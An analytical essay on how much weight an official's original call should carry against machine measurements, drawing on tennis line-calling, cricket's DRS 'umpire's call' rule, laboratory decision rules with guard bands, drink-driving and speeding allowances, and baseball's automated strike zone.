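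Collins and Evans suggest special treatment for any tennis reading with less than, say, 99% confidence. The authorities might replay the point, for example, or let the umpire rule with the machine's stated confidence as a guide. If the umpire kept the original call, a 99% rule would create a band of 10.5 mm either side of the line. At 8 mm from the line, inside that band, the machine is right 96% of the time and the official perhaps 64%. A margin that wide therefore needs a justification other than the umpire's eyesight.

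### Checking the assumptions

The formula assumes that the machine and the official make independent errors, meaning that among balls that landed on the same side of the line, the official is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. This assumption may fail in cricket, where the umpire and the tracker both judge an lbw by predicting the ball's path from the same short stretch of flight. It may also fail in medicine if software learns from radiologists' past reports and repeats their mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence between people and programs in their two sets of images.

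The table shows what shared errors do in 100 cases where the machine is right 75% of the time and the official 60%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 15 |
| Only the machine right | 30 | 25 |
| Only the official right | 15 | 10 |
| Chance they are right when they agree | 82% | 77% |
| Chance the machine is right when they disagree | 67% | 71% |

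When the official and the machine may make the same mistakes, their agreement is less reassuring, but a disagreement is a stronger reason to follow the machine. Shared mistakes never show up as disagreements, so more of the disagreements that remain are due to the official's own errors. The edge of the band doesn't move as long as both kinds of mistake are equally serious, because it is still best to follow the more accurate source.

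A flat prior is a good assumption in tennis. Of the 474,097 bounces in Almog and colleagues' data, 0.70% landed within 20 mm of a line and 3.55% within 100 mm. The first figure is 19.7% of the second, close to the 20% expected if balls landed evenly across that range. Even if landings became twice as common with every 20 mm further into the court, the correction would add only 0.7 mm to the reading.

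But players don't choose their challenges at random. An article in Slate reports that coaches in American football's National Football League won 40% to 50% of their challenges, up from 29% in 1999, although a reversal required "indisputable visual evidence". The article suggests that coaches had learned to pick better cases. If nearly all those reversals were correct, officials were right on at most 50% to 60% of the challenged calls. The formula for a challenge system should therefore use the official's record on challenged calls.

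Officials' accuracy also differs between the two sides of the line. Almog and colleagues found that, before players could challenge calls, officials called only 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in", and were wrong on about 25% of the balls that landed just outside. If half of these close balls were in, officials must have been wrong on about 39% of the balls that landed just inside. An "in" call is therefore stronger evidence than an "out" call, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 compared with 1.9. On these figures, an "in" call should stand against a reading of up to 2.5 mm out, but an "out" call only against a reading of up to 1.8 mm in. The actual limits are narrower because officials do worse than these averages on the very closest balls, but a designer should still ask for separate accuracy rates for balls that land in and balls that land out.

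The assumption most likely to fail outside sport is that the person had no information the machine lacked. Almog and colleagues think tennis leaves little room for such private information, since the only question is where the ball landed. A radiologist, though, may know that a patient had surgery where the software has flagged a shadow.

Tennis could still produce an exception. Suppose a line judge sees chalk fly up as the ball lands, and calls based on flying chalk are right 98% of the time. The band for those calls should be 9.2 mm either side, not 0.7 mm. A rule that records only "in" or "out" gives such a call the same weight as any other close call. The official needs a way to report the chalk, and someone has to weigh it against the reading, which turns an override into an inform arrangement. Asking officials how sure they are would probably work less well. Kerrigan and colleagues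 chose not to rely on stated confidence, partly because people find it hard to judge their own accuracy.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculations so far treat a wrong "in" and a wrong "out" as equally bad. If *p* is the probability that the ball was in, ruling it in carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrong "in". Ruling it out carries an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a wrong "out". Ruling it in is therefore better when

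*p* > cost of a wrong "in" / (cost of a wrong "in" + cost of a wrong "out").

If the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Criminal law uses a much higher one. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal and puts the threshold at 10/11, or 91%. *Standards of Review in Law and Sports* (Calandrillo and Davison, 2017) reports that when an American judge asked colleagues what "beyond a reasonable doubt" meant as a percentage, their answers ran from 76% to 95%, which imply that a wrongful conviction is between 3 and 19 times as bad.

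When one kind of error is worse than the other, the band of readings in which the first call should decide shifts off centre. The next table gives its limits for a standard deviation of 4.5 mm.

| Official's accuracy | Equal costs | Wrong "in" twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.1 mm out to 1.1 mm in | 0.8 mm in to 3.0 mm in |
| 75% | 3.0 mm out to 3.0 mm in | 1.1 mm out to 4.8 mm in |
| 90% | 5.8 mm out to 5.8 mm in | 4.1 mm out to 7.3 mm in |

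In the first row, the whole band moves inside the line. A ball that the machine measures as 0.5 mm in should be called "out" even if the official also said "in", because the reading and the official's call together still leave too much doubt. Engineers do something similar with guard bands, which shift a limit so that doubtful cases always go the same way.

Replay rules in sport usually add a different cost, which applies to any reversal, whichever way the first call went. Let *w* be the cost of a wrong final ruling, *k* the cost of making a reversal, and *q* the probability that the first call was wrong. Leaving the call alone has an expected cost of *qw*, and reversing it costs (1 − *q*)*w* + *k*. Reversal is worthwhile when

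*q* > ½ + *k*/(2*w*).

If a reversal itself does a fifth as much harm as a wrong ruling, the official should reverse at 60% confidence. Requiring 90% confidence implies that the reversal does 80% as much harm. Slate's article similarly argues that the NFL's standard would make sense if it were better to leave ten wrong calls standing than to reverse one correct call, a preference it calls "silly" for a system meant to reduce errors.

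A penalty for reversing a call widens the band in both directions instead of shifting it. With a 90% standard, the band extends 5.8 mm either side even if the first call provides no evidence. If the official is right 60% of the time, it extends only another 0.9 mm. Under a rule like this, nearly all of the first call's weight comes from being the default.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with evidence

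People sometimes defend deference to umpires by pointing out that appeal courts often accept a trial judge's findings of fact. Calandrillo and Davison reply that courts do so because the trial judge had better information, not because the judge decided first. In sport, the replay official usually has better information, with several camera angles and slow motion. Video is also weakening the case for deference in court. Sabatino (2024), a New Jersey appellate judge, writes that deference "may be inappropriate when recordings clearly contradict" an earlier finding that matters to the case, but warns that footage can be incomplete or blurry.

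The remaining reasons for keeping the first call are speed, authority, finality and the drawbacks of reversing it. A good way to test each reason is to ask whether it would still justify keeping the call if a machine that is almost never wrong contradicted it.

Speed would not justify giving the first call extra weight once the machine reading is available, because ignoring a result already on the screen saves no time. A strict standard for overturning calls can save time indirectly by discouraging coaches from challenging, but Calandrillo and Davison point out that limiting the number of challenges does this without making the rulings less accurate. If the machine is slow, speed can be a reason not to consult it on every call.

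The argument that frequent reversals undermine officials' authority by making them look incompetent gets weaker as the machine improves. Viewers can see the replay too, and Slate's article argues that watching a mistake stand damages respect more than watching an official correct it. In the 2016 Super Bowl, the NFL's championship game, the referee ruled that a Carolina player had failed to catch a pass. A former Super Bowl referee told the television audience that he would reverse the call, but it stood, which probably did not help the officials' authority. The argument is stronger for discretionary judgments, such as whether contact was rough enough to penalise, where there may be no measurement to contradict the official.

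Some people want humans to run the game, and more accurate technology wouldn't prove them wrong. *Why You Don't Have to Choose between Accuracy and Human Officiating* (2019), a philosophy article, proposes writing rules around things people can judge well. Rulings in American football, for instance, could depend on whether the ball crossed a clearly marked line instead of exactly where it came to rest. Any boundary will still produce close cases, but coarser rules should produce fewer. The article concludes, however, that the changes needed are a good argument for using the technology.

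Finality would matter even if the machine were perfect, because players and spectators need to know when a result is settled. A flawless reading that arrives after three more points have been played can't be applied without undoing those points as well. This supports a deadline for reviews, but not a margin for readings that arrive on time.

The harm a reversal can do also still matters, and it can depend on which call is reversed. As Almog and colleagues explain, when a tennis official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, the correction gives the point to the other player. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, which can't be resumed from where it was. The chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and a replay may take away an advantage that a player had earned. A tennis authority could therefore reasonably require more certainty to reverse an "out" call than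 an "in" call.

With a very accurate machine, though, this extra demand would rarely change a ruling. If the standard deviation were 0.5 mm, the probability that a reading put the ball on the correct side of the line would be between 50% and 60% only for readings within little more than a tenth of a millimetre of the line. Nearly all other readings would meet both standards, and the first call should then stand only if undoing it would do more harm than the mistake.

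## Cricket's umpire's call, step by step

In an lbw review, the third umpire answers five questions in a fixed order: whether the delivery was fair, whether the ball touched the bat first, where it bounced, where it hit the batter, and whether it would have hit the wicket. Only the last two have a margin. The lbw rules are essentially the same in the ICC's conditions for the 2026 Men's T20 World Cup and for the women's tournament, and in the ECB's protocol for English domestic matches.

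### The five checks

The third umpire first checks for a no-ball, an illegal delivery from which a batter can't be out lbw. The third umpire has already checked the bowler's feet on replay, so this check covers other faults, such as a ball that reaches the batter above waist height without bouncing.

The third umpire next uses replays and a sound-based detector to check whether the ball touched the bat before hitting the batter, which would rule out lbw. The equipment varies between series. IANS's *'Sonic' technology to be part of DRS for first time in IND-NZ series* (2026) reports that New Zealand and India were to use a new audio detector from October 2026, after what New Zealand's board called extensive testing and independent assessment.

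The ball-tracking system then provides three readings. The first is the pitching point, where the ball bounced. If the ball's centre landed to the leg side (the side where the batter's legs are) of the strip between the two sets of stumps, the batter is not out. If it landed inside the strip or on the opposite "off" side, the batter can still be out. Pitching has no marginal category, so a centre one millimetre outside leg stump is enough to reverse an "out".

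The cameras record both the bounce and the ball reaching the pad, so the need to predict the ball's path to the wicket can't be why impact has a marginal category and the bounce doesn't. The protocol gives no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a ball touches the ground almost directly beneath its centre, so the centre is a natural reference point, while a ball that hits a pad can be partly in line with the stumps and partly outside. Even so, a tracking error of a few millimetres can put a bounce on the wrong side of the strip, and the rule makes no allowance for it.

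Impact is "in line" if the ball's centre was between the outer edges of the outer stumps when it hit the batter. It is "umpire's call" if part of the ball was between them but its centre was not, and "outside" if no part of the ball was.

If the impact reading shows that the ball hit the batter outside the line of off stump, the batter can be out lbw only if they made no genuine attempt to play the ball. Ball tracking doesn't measure intent, so the on-field umpire reports whether the batter played a shot, and the third umpire assumes they did unless told otherwise. *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS* (Muthu, 2021) describes a change that lets players ask the umpire about this before they decide whether to review.

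Finally, the system predicts whether the ball would have touched the wicket. The reading is "hitting" if the ball's centre would have been inside the outline of the stumps and bails, "umpire's call" if the ball would have touched the wicket with its centre outside that outline, and "missing" if it would not have touched the wicket.

| Check | Possible readings | Needed to change "not out" to "out" | Enough to change "out" to "not out" |
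|---|---|---|---|
| Pitching | In line, outside off, outside leg | In line or outside off | Outside leg |
| Impact, after a shot | In line, umpire's call, outside | In line | Outside |
| Impact, no shot | As above, with the side noted | In line, umpire's call on the off side, or outside off | Outside leg |
| Wicket | Hitting, umpire's call, missing | Hitting | Missing |

A fielding captain needs favourable readings on pitching, impact and wicket to overturn a "not out", whereas a batter needs a favourable reading on only one of the three to overturn an "out".

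An extra rule protects a "not out" when the batter is a long way down the pitch. Even if the tracking shows the ball hitting the stumps, the call stands if the ball struck the batter 300 cm or more from them. It also stands if the distance was between 250 and 300 cm and the ball had travelled less than 40 cm since bouncing. The rule presumably exists because these predictions are less certain. *Television killed the umpiring star*, Date's essay on the 2016 version of the rule, cites a 2011 interview in which Paul Hawkins of Hawk-Eye said there was either enough data for a reliable prediction or there wasn't. The tracking system classed anything under 40 cm of travel after the bounce as an "extreme" lbw.

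The limits are a crude guide to how uncertain a prediction is. The simple tracker described earlier measures two points after the bounce with errors of 2 mm and extends a straight line through them. If the ball travels two metres after bouncing and hits the pad 310 cm from the stumps, the prediction has a standard deviation of about 6 mm, but under the rule it cannot reverse a "not out". If the ball travels only 30 cm after bouncing and hits the pad 240 cm from the stumps, the reading counts, even though the standard deviation is about 24 mm.

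The limits also apply only to reviews of "not out", so a long prediction considered too uncertain to overturn "not out" can still overturn "out". If the umpire gave the batter out from 310 cm and the tracking shows the ball missing by a millimetre, the batter survives.

If a ball hits the batter without bouncing but would have bounced before reaching the wicket, the system can't predict how high it would have risen. It shows the path from directly above, and the third umpire reports only on the sideways line. The on-field umpire has to judge the height, so this is one lbw review in which the umpire still has a decision to make after the machine's result.

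### The same ball after two different calls

Suppose a batter steps forward, plays a shot and misses, and a fair delivery hits the front pad 180 cm from the stumps. The ball bounced and hit the pad in line with the stumps. The tracking system predicts that its centre would have passed 10 mm outside the outer edge of leg stump. A men's cricket ball has a radius of about 36 mm, so it would have overlapped the stump by about 26 mm.

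Say the umpire gave the batter out, and the batter asks for a review. None of the first four checks gives a reason to change the call. Only a wicket reading of "missing" would now overturn it, but the reading is "umpire's call", so the batter is still out.

If the umpire instead gives the same ball not out and the fielding captain asks for a review, the first four checks all support the captain. But the wicket reading is still "umpire's call", and only "hitting" would overturn the decision, so the batter stays in.

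The table shows what happens to other balls on nearly the same path. The last column assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve with no bias and a standard deviation of 10 mm. This is pessimistic if Hawkins was right that most predictions are within 5 mm.

| Predicted centre of the ball | Contact with the stump | If the umpire said out | If the umpire said not out | Chance of hitting, from tracking alone |
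|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm inside the edge | Overlaps by 37 mm | Out | Out | 99.99% |
| 10 mm outside | Overlaps by 26 mm | Out | Not out | 99.5% |
| 35 mm outside | Overlaps by 1 mm | Out | Not out | 54% |
| 37 mm outside | Misses by 1 mm | Not out | Not out | 46% |

The margin covers only balls that the system predicts will hit, from one that would clip the stump by a millimetre to one that would hit it with nearly half its width. A predicted miss, even by a millimetre, overturns an "out".

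A "not out" is therefore much better protected than an "out". To reverse a "not out", the tracking has to show an overlap of at least 36 mm. If the tracking error has a standard deviation of 10 mm, there is only about a 1 in 6,000 chance that such a ball would have missed. To reverse an "out", the tracking only has to make a miss slightly more likely than a hit, and a miss may not be more likely once we count the umpire's opinion as evidence. When an umpire who gets 60% of close calls right says "out" and the tracking shows a miss by 1 mm, the probability that the ball would have hit is about 56%, so the reversal is probably wrong.

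This helped Sachin Tendulkar in the 2011 World Cup semi-final against Pakistan. Umpire Ian Gould gave him out lbw to a ball from Saeed Ajmal. According to Date, the tracking then showed the ball barely missing leg stump, so Tendulkar stayed in. Date thinks no one could have faulted the original decision. It would have stood if there had been a margin on both sides.

### Half a ball against the prediction error

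The 36 mm margin is about seven times the 5 mm error that Hawkins gave for most predictions, and nearly twice the 20 mm he gave for difficult ones. It is also far wider than the umpire's judgment can justify as evidence. If the tracking has a standard deviation of 10 mm and the umpire is right on 75% of close balls, the umpire's decision should stand only when the reading is within about 7 mm of the line between hitting and missing. The umpire would have to be right on 99.98% of close balls to justify a 36 mm margin.

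By a rough calculation, if readings are spread evenly across the 36 mm margin, about 89% of those balls would have hit the wicket. If an umpire with 75% accuracy said "not out" to them, about 73% of the decisions that survive on a marginal wicket reading would be wrong under the lbw law. If the standard deviation were 20 mm, the figure would be about 55%. Real umpires and tracking errors may not fit these assumptions, but the errors would have to be much larger than the published figures before more of the surviving "not out" calls were correct than wrong.

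Date offers a defence from engineering, where builders make concrete beams deeper than the calculations require to cover what the calculations leave out. Ball tracking has similar gaps, because grounds differ in camera positions and video quality, and a faster ball appears in fewer frames. This is a good reason to allow for more error than the company reports, especially as outsiders have seen so little of the test data. Hawk-Eye and Virtual Eye have also used different methods, and Date reports that the head of Virtual Eye was less confident in the predictions. He suggested giving television umpires a switch to ignore the tracking in some circumstances.

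But unknown errors can move a prediction in either direction. If the system might be out by 20 mm for reasons nobody has measured, a reading that shows the ball missing by 1 mm is as doubtful as one that shows it hitting by 1 mm. A safety factor would therefore support a margin on both sides of the line.

The half-ball margin also has no particular connection with the cameras' accuracy. Women play with a slightly smaller ball, so their margin is a millimetre or two narrower, though a smaller ball is no easier to track. The rule is attractive because viewers can apply it themselves, by looking at the picture to see whether the centre of the ball is on the stumps. A margin that changed with the length of flight would fit the errors better, but spectators would have to take each result on trust.

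The traditional view that batters should get the benefit of the doubt could explain the one-sided margin only in part. It could justify requiring more certainty for "out" than for "not out", because a dismissed batter may not bat again in the innings, while a bowler wrongly denied a wicket can bowl another ball. But when the tracking shows the ball clipping the stumps by a millimetre, the umpire's original call stands, so a batter who was given out gets no benefit from the doubt.

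### What the third umpire may say about doubt

Under the ICC protocol, the third umpire must report that the replays are "inconclusive" unless able to decide with "a high degree of confidence" that the original call should change. That phrase has no numerical threshold. The third umpire also must not answer the on-field umpire in terms of likelihoods or probabilities.

The ban has practical advantages. An on-field umpire told there was a 70% chance of an edge would have to decide whether that was enough while the players and crowd waited, and another umpire might treat the same figure differently. A plain answer also makes it clear who was responsible for judging the replay. A spoken "70%" may also sound more precise than it is.

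The disadvantage is that nobody else knows what standard the third umpire used. One may reverse a catch at 80% confidence and another only at 98%, and both can describe the evidence in the same words. If third umpires privately recorded a percentage before announcing each result, the ICC could compare their standards and later check the percentages when better footage turned up. What they tell the on-field umpire would not need to change.

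The protocol is also inconsistent. Its "high degree of confidence" standard works for questions such as whether the ball touched the bat, where a person has to interpret the pictures and sound. But for ball tracking, the reading determines the result, so an "out" is reversed when the system shows the ball missing the stumps by 1 mm, even though it would be unreasonable to be highly confident that it would miss.

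Viewers see very little of this uncertainty. Date reports that Hawk-Eye once proposed drawing an "uncertainty ellipse" around the predicted ball, but broadcasters turned it down because they wanted a definite picture. The main sign of doubt on the screen is the label "umpire's call", which is often misleading. Under the assumptions above, a ball predicted to overlap the stump by 26 mm gets the label although it is almost certain to hit, while a ball predicted to miss by 1 mm doesn't get it although it has a nearly even chance of hitting.

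### Changes to the zone and the defaults

The margin was wider before 2016. For the tracking to reverse a "not out", the ball's centre had to be between the centres of off and leg stumps. The ICC then moved the limits to the outer edges of those stumps. A stump is up to 38 mm thick, so this widened the target by 20%, from about 191 mm to 229 mm, and cut the margin at each side from about 55 mm to 36 mm.

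In 2017 the ICC changed the rules so that a team keeps its review if umpire's call is the only reason the decision stands, according to a summary from India's board, the BCCI. This seems fair, since the team may well have been right about the ball.

The next change, in 2021, raised the top of the zone. The ICC's older *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)* put it at the bottom of the bails. Muthu explains that balls just clipping the bails had therefore stayed with the umpire's call, and that the change extended the zone to the top of the bails. In 2025 the ICC replaced the rectangular zone with the actual outline of the stumps and bails. The difference is small, but the outline should leave out bits of empty air that a rectangle would include.

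The 2016 and 2021 changes both made a "not out" easier to reverse. Neither moved the line between "umpire's call" and "missing", so an "out" remained as easy to reverse as before.

In 2025, the ICC also changed the default for reviews that begin with a catch and turn into an lbw question. Under the old rule, the third umpire considered lbw as if the on-field call had been "not out", so a marginal tracking result kept the batter in. Gollapudi (2025), in *Stop clock for Tests, no ball change after use of saliva*, reports that the lbw graphic would now be labelled "out", so the same marginal result dismisses the batter.

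The original "out" is hardly evidence about lbw, but the new default is probably right about lbw more often than the old one was, because most balls with a marginal wicket reading would have hit the stumps. Oddly, two identical balls can now have different results even though no umpire judged either of them for lbw. If the umpire thought the first batter had edged a catch and the second had not, only the first is out on a marginal reading.

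For catches, by contrast, the ICC removed a default in 2023 by abolishing the soft signal in international cricket. Its cricket committee had concluded that soft signals were unnecessary and sometimes confusing.

Without the signal, the third umpire has to reach a decision even when the pictures are poor. The ICC protocol sets an explicit default for some other umpire referrals. For example, if replays can't show whether a ball touched an overhead camera, the third umpire presumes that it did not. The clauses on doubtful catches have no such default. A default of "not out" would let the third umpire decide without treating poor footage as conclusive.

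If the umpire decides a catch without referring it and a player then asks for a review, however, the original decision stands when the replays are inconclusive. So the ICC still gives weight to the view of an umpire who was willing to decide, but not to that of one who asked for help. The distinction is sensible, although an umpire's willingness to decide is only a rough sign of accuracy.

The newest international playing conditions took effect on October 1, 2026. *Key changes across formats with new ICC Playing Conditions* (Tripathi, 2026) and *ICC introduces key changes to playing conditions across formats* (Geo News, 2026) list changes to time-wasting penalties, overthrows and the size of women's cricket balls, among other things, but neither lists a change to umpire's call.

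### The dispute over umpire's call

Many leading players have wanted to abolish umpire's call. Tendulkar argued in 2020 that if the tracking shows the ball hitting the stumps, the batter should be out whatever the umpire decided. Ben Stokes, England's captain, said much the same in 2024. According to Muthu, Virat Kohli complained during India's 2021 one-day series against England that the rule caused a lot of confusion. Date quotes the former Sri Lanka captain Kumar Sangakkara asking why a faint touch of the bat counts in full when a faint touch of the stumps does not.

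Date replies to Sangakkara that an edge actually happens, while the ball in an lbw appeal never reaches the stumps. That difference is why some margin makes sense. But a predicted miss is just as hypothetical as a predicted hit, and the ICC lets a predicted miss of one millimetre change the result.

Any rule that sometimes defers to a first call will allow the same ball to be out or not out depending on that call, which weakens the players' complaint about this. The umpire's view is a reasonable way to settle the decision when a tracking system can't determine whether the ball would have hit the stumps. The better complaint is that the current margin also includes thousands of possible paths for which the system can clearly determine this.

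Date makes much the same case for the rule as Anil Kumble, whose ICC committee kept it in 2021. Both see a review as a check for clear umpiring errors rather than a fresh decision on the appeal. Date also questions why an umpire should have to stand in the sun for six hours if the tracking always prevailed.

One reply is that players leave most decisions alone. Date cites ICC data from 2013 to 2016 showing that they reviewed about one lbw decision in four. Umpires would still decide the rest, as well as everything in the many matches played without tracking. But Date's worry about where this leads is reasonable. Wimbledon introduced machine review in 2007 and had replaced all its line judges by 2025.

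Kumble's defence is also hard to reconcile with the one-sided margin. A review system that corrects only clear errors should not overturn an "out" because of a predicted miss of one millimetre, yet this one does. It also lets some clearly wrong "not out" decisions stand. If the tracking shows the ball overlapping the stump by 30 mm, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, the chance that the ball would have missed is roughly 1 in 700.

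Another argument for the margin is that removing it would make the target about 38% larger. For a "not out" to be reversed, the ball's centre now has to be inside an area about 229 mm wide and 724 mm high. If any contact with the wicket were enough, the centre could be up to 36 mm further out at either side or at the top. Bowlers would win more reviews, umpires would probably start giving more batters out, and matches might become shorter.

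Those concerns are legitimate, but they are about how hard batting should be, not how far to trust a camera. Under the lbw law, a ball that would only clip the wicket counts as hitting it. If administrators want batters to survive such balls, they could change the law to require that at least half the ball would hit the wicket. Umpires could then apply the same target to every appeal, and an "out" would no longer stand when the reading shows the ball barely touching the stumps.

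If they want a margin for uncertainty instead, they could make it narrower and put it on both sides. With a standard deviation of 10 mm, a margin of about 16 mm either side of the line between hitting and missing would require 95% confidence, from the tracking alone, to reverse either call. The target for reversing a "not out" would grow by about 21% instead of 38%. But some batters would have to leave the field while the screen showed the ball missing the stumps by a centimetre. Stokes's comments in 2024 followed a Test in Rajkot in which his teammate Zak Crawley was given out and the decision stood on umpire's call, although the replay appeared to show the ball missing. England asked the match referee for an explanation.

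## Margins that favour one side, and rulings with no margin

Under cricket's "umpire's call" rule, the umpire's original decision stands when the reading is doubtful. There are two main alternatives. A court or laboratory can resolve doubt in favour of the same side every time, whatever the initial judgement was. A league can instead follow the reading however close it is to the threshold, and accept that some rulings will be wrong.

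### Decision rules in laboratories

Testing laboratories face this problem whenever a result falls close to a limit. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a "decision rule", which sets out how to allow for measurement uncertainty when stating whether something meets a requirement (Morehouse, *Decision Rule Guidance*, 2024). The standard leaves the choice of rule open. Guidance on the website of IECEx, a certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, explains that no single rule could suit every kind of testing.

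OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide also known as JCGM 106, describes the main options. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the reading. For example, a factory's waste water might be allowed to contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. An inspector who passes every sample that reads 10 or less is using 10 as both limits, which the guide calls "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". If a sample reads almost exactly 10, the inspector has about a 50% chance of being wrong whether they pass or fail it.

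A guard band moves the acceptance limit away from the tolerance limit. Suppose the tolerance limit is 10 nanograms and the standard uncertainty is 1 nanogram. An inspector who approves the water only at a reading of 8 or less can be at least 97.7% sure that it meets the limit. An inspector who fines the factory only at 12 or more can be equally sure that the water exceeds it. A reading of 11 leads to neither approval nor a fine. Doubt therefore counts against the factory when it wants approval and in its favour when it faces a fine.

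The width of the guard band should depend on the consequences of the decision. In the guide's speeding example, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h. Since 99.9% of a bell curve lies below 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, the threshold reading *v* must satisfy *v* − 3.09 × 0.02*v* = 100, which gives about 107 km/h.

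Another of the guide's examples is a screening test for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that some farm animals also produce naturally. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and the laboratory needs to be only 95% sure that a sample exceeds it, because a suspicious result leads to a second test, not a penalty. Ten trial samples gave a standard deviation of 0.20. An estimate from so few samples is rough, so the guide adds 1.83 standard deviations to the threshold instead of the 1.64 that a bell curve would require, which gives a cut-off of 2.37.

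TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022) makes simple acceptance the testing company's default and leaves uncertainty out of the verdict. But UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, explains in an appendix why simple acceptance criteria can't be a valid decision rule on their own. The OIML guide suggests limiting the uncertainty first, which is a sensible compromise. In its example of checking a measuring instrument, twice the standard uncertainty may be at most a third of the instrument's maximum permitted error. The laboratory will still get some close cases wrong, but everyone knows how close a case has to be before a wrong verdict is likely.

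### A blood-alcohol reading of 84

Suppose the legal limit for drivers is 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. A driver's sample reads 84, and the standard uncertainty is 2. If all true levels in that region were equally likely beforehand, there is a 97.7% probability that the driver was over the limit. That assumption is fairly safe here, because the probability would still be 97.3% even if the number of drivers halved with every additional 20 mg.

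The laboratory then deducts 6 mg, which leaves 78, and the prosecutor brings no charge. A charge would require a reading above 86, which is three standard uncertainties over the limit. The table shows how the deduction changes a driver's chance of being charged.

| True level (mg) | Chance of a charge, no deduction | Chance of a charge, 6 mg deducted |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 80 | 50% | 0.1% |
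| 82 | 84% | 2% |
| 84 | 98% | 16% |
| 86 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 90 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The deduction protects nearly every driver at or below the limit, but it also lets off most drivers whose true level is 84. A small difference between readings can still decide who is charged. If two drivers both have a true level of 86, random error may put one reading at 85 and the other at 87, so that only one of them faces a charge. That driver is unlucky but not wrongly convicted, because both were over the limit.

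Whether a 6 mg deduction is too much depends on how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. At a reading of 86, the probability that the driver is over the limit is 99.87%. Under the cost formula, that is the right threshold if a wrongful conviction is about 740 times as bad. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one would require a probability of only 91%, which a deduction of 2.7 mg would provide.

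The best argument for the other 3.3 mg is that the stated uncertainty may omit some sources of error. The OIML guide assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant bias it knows about, but there may be unknown ones. If the laboratory's readings were 2 mg too high without anyone noticing, a reading of 86 would give 97.7% confidence instead of 99.87%. A deduction of this size would not help if somebody had swapped two samples.

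A criminal court has good reason to let doubt favour the defendant, whatever the arresting officer thought. The prosecution has to prove its case, so the default is acquittal. The officer is also on the accusing side, unlike a cricket umpire, who is neutral between two teams with equal claims. Officers often test drivers because they already suspect them, so if their opinion settled doubtful readings, nearly all of those readings would lead to a charge.

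The court can still hear other evidence from the officer, for instance that the car was swerving. Many countries also have a separate offence of driving while impaired that doesn't depend on a blood reading.

### Allowances for alcohol and speed

Forensic laboratories in the United Kingdom subtract 6 mg from blood-alcohol results up to 100 mg per 100 millilitres, and 6% from higher ones. In England and Wales, the breath-alcohol limit is 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres, but prosecutors do not normally bring a case below 40. German authorities subtract 3 km/h from measured speeds up to 100 km/h, and 3% from higher speeds.

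Some allowances are much wider than the measurement error. British police guidance suggests taking action at 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. With the 2% uncertainty from the OIML example, a reading of 35 is about seven standard uncertainties above 30, so doubt about the radar can't be the main reason for the allowance. Wang and colleagues point out that speed-camera thresholds also reflect custom, since police officers don't usually ticket people for driving 1 mph over the limit.

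Leniency is acceptable, but an authority should say how much of its allowance is for measurement error and how much is for leniency. Otherwise nobody can tell whether buying a more accurate radar is a reason to reduce the allowance.

### The case for following the reading

Baseball's challenge system has neither a guard band nor an umpire's call. Under the rules MLB (2025) announced for the 2026 season, a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches any part of the zone, and the tracking result replaces the umpire's decision. Defector's *What Is A Strike?* notes that the system overturns or confirms calls even on pitches within its stated margin of error, about one-sixth of an inch.

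This happens fairly often. Of the 175 challenges in the first 47 games of the season, 12 involved pitches within one-sixth of an inch of the edge, and 42 were decided by less than half an inch (Passan, 2026, *MLB 2026*). TechSpot's *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time* describes a game in which the system upheld two calls on pitches 0.1 inch from the edge.

The league's published figures suggest a standard deviation of about 0.15 inches along each axis. If the distances were spread evenly, three or four of the dozen closest rulings were probably wrong, along with about one of the next 30. That makes four or five wrong rulings out of 175.

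Letting the umpire's call stand within one-sixth of an inch would probably have made things worse. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that the system overturned slightly more than half of all challenged calls that season. A reasonable guess is that umpires were right on about half of the dozen closest. On that guess, keeping their calls would have produced about six wrong results instead of three or four.

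A guard band wouldn't help much either. Always counting doubtful pitches as strikes would benefit pitchers, but it wouldn't favour either team, since both pitch and bat. It would just make the zone bigger, and a pitch one millimetre from the new edge would be as hard to call as a pitch one millimetre from the old one. South Korea's top league has openly enlarged its zone. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, explain that the league's automated zone extends 2 cm beyond the plate on each side.

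The same is true of tennis. Suppose the standard uncertainty is 4.5 mm and the system calls a ball out only if it reads at least 9 mm out. Every "out" call would then be at least 97.7% certain, but the court would in effect be 9 mm larger on every side for both players.

Professional tennis began using Hawk-Eye in 2006 and cricket followed in 2009, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Algorithms Take the Field* (2025). Tennis has no equivalent of cricket's umpire's call. Tournaments where the system makes every line call couldn't have one, because they have no line judge's decision to fall back on, even when the system fails, as part of it did at Wimbledon in 2025. A margin at these tournaments would need some other default, such as replaying the point.

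The Korean league also provides the best evidence that following the machine's reading treats players equally. Since 2024 a machine has made every ball-strike call there, and players can't challenge it. Cho and Lee compared calls on more than a million pitches from before and after the change. On pitches near the edge of the zone, human umpires' calls had depended on the count, the number of balls and strikes so far in the batter's turn. Umpires called strikes 6.1 percentage points more often when the count favoured the batter, and 6.7 points less often when the batter already had two strikes. They had also favoured star batters slightly, and some catchers were consistently good at making doubtful pitches look like strikes. Under the machine, the effect of the count was undetectable, and the differences between catchers looked like chance.

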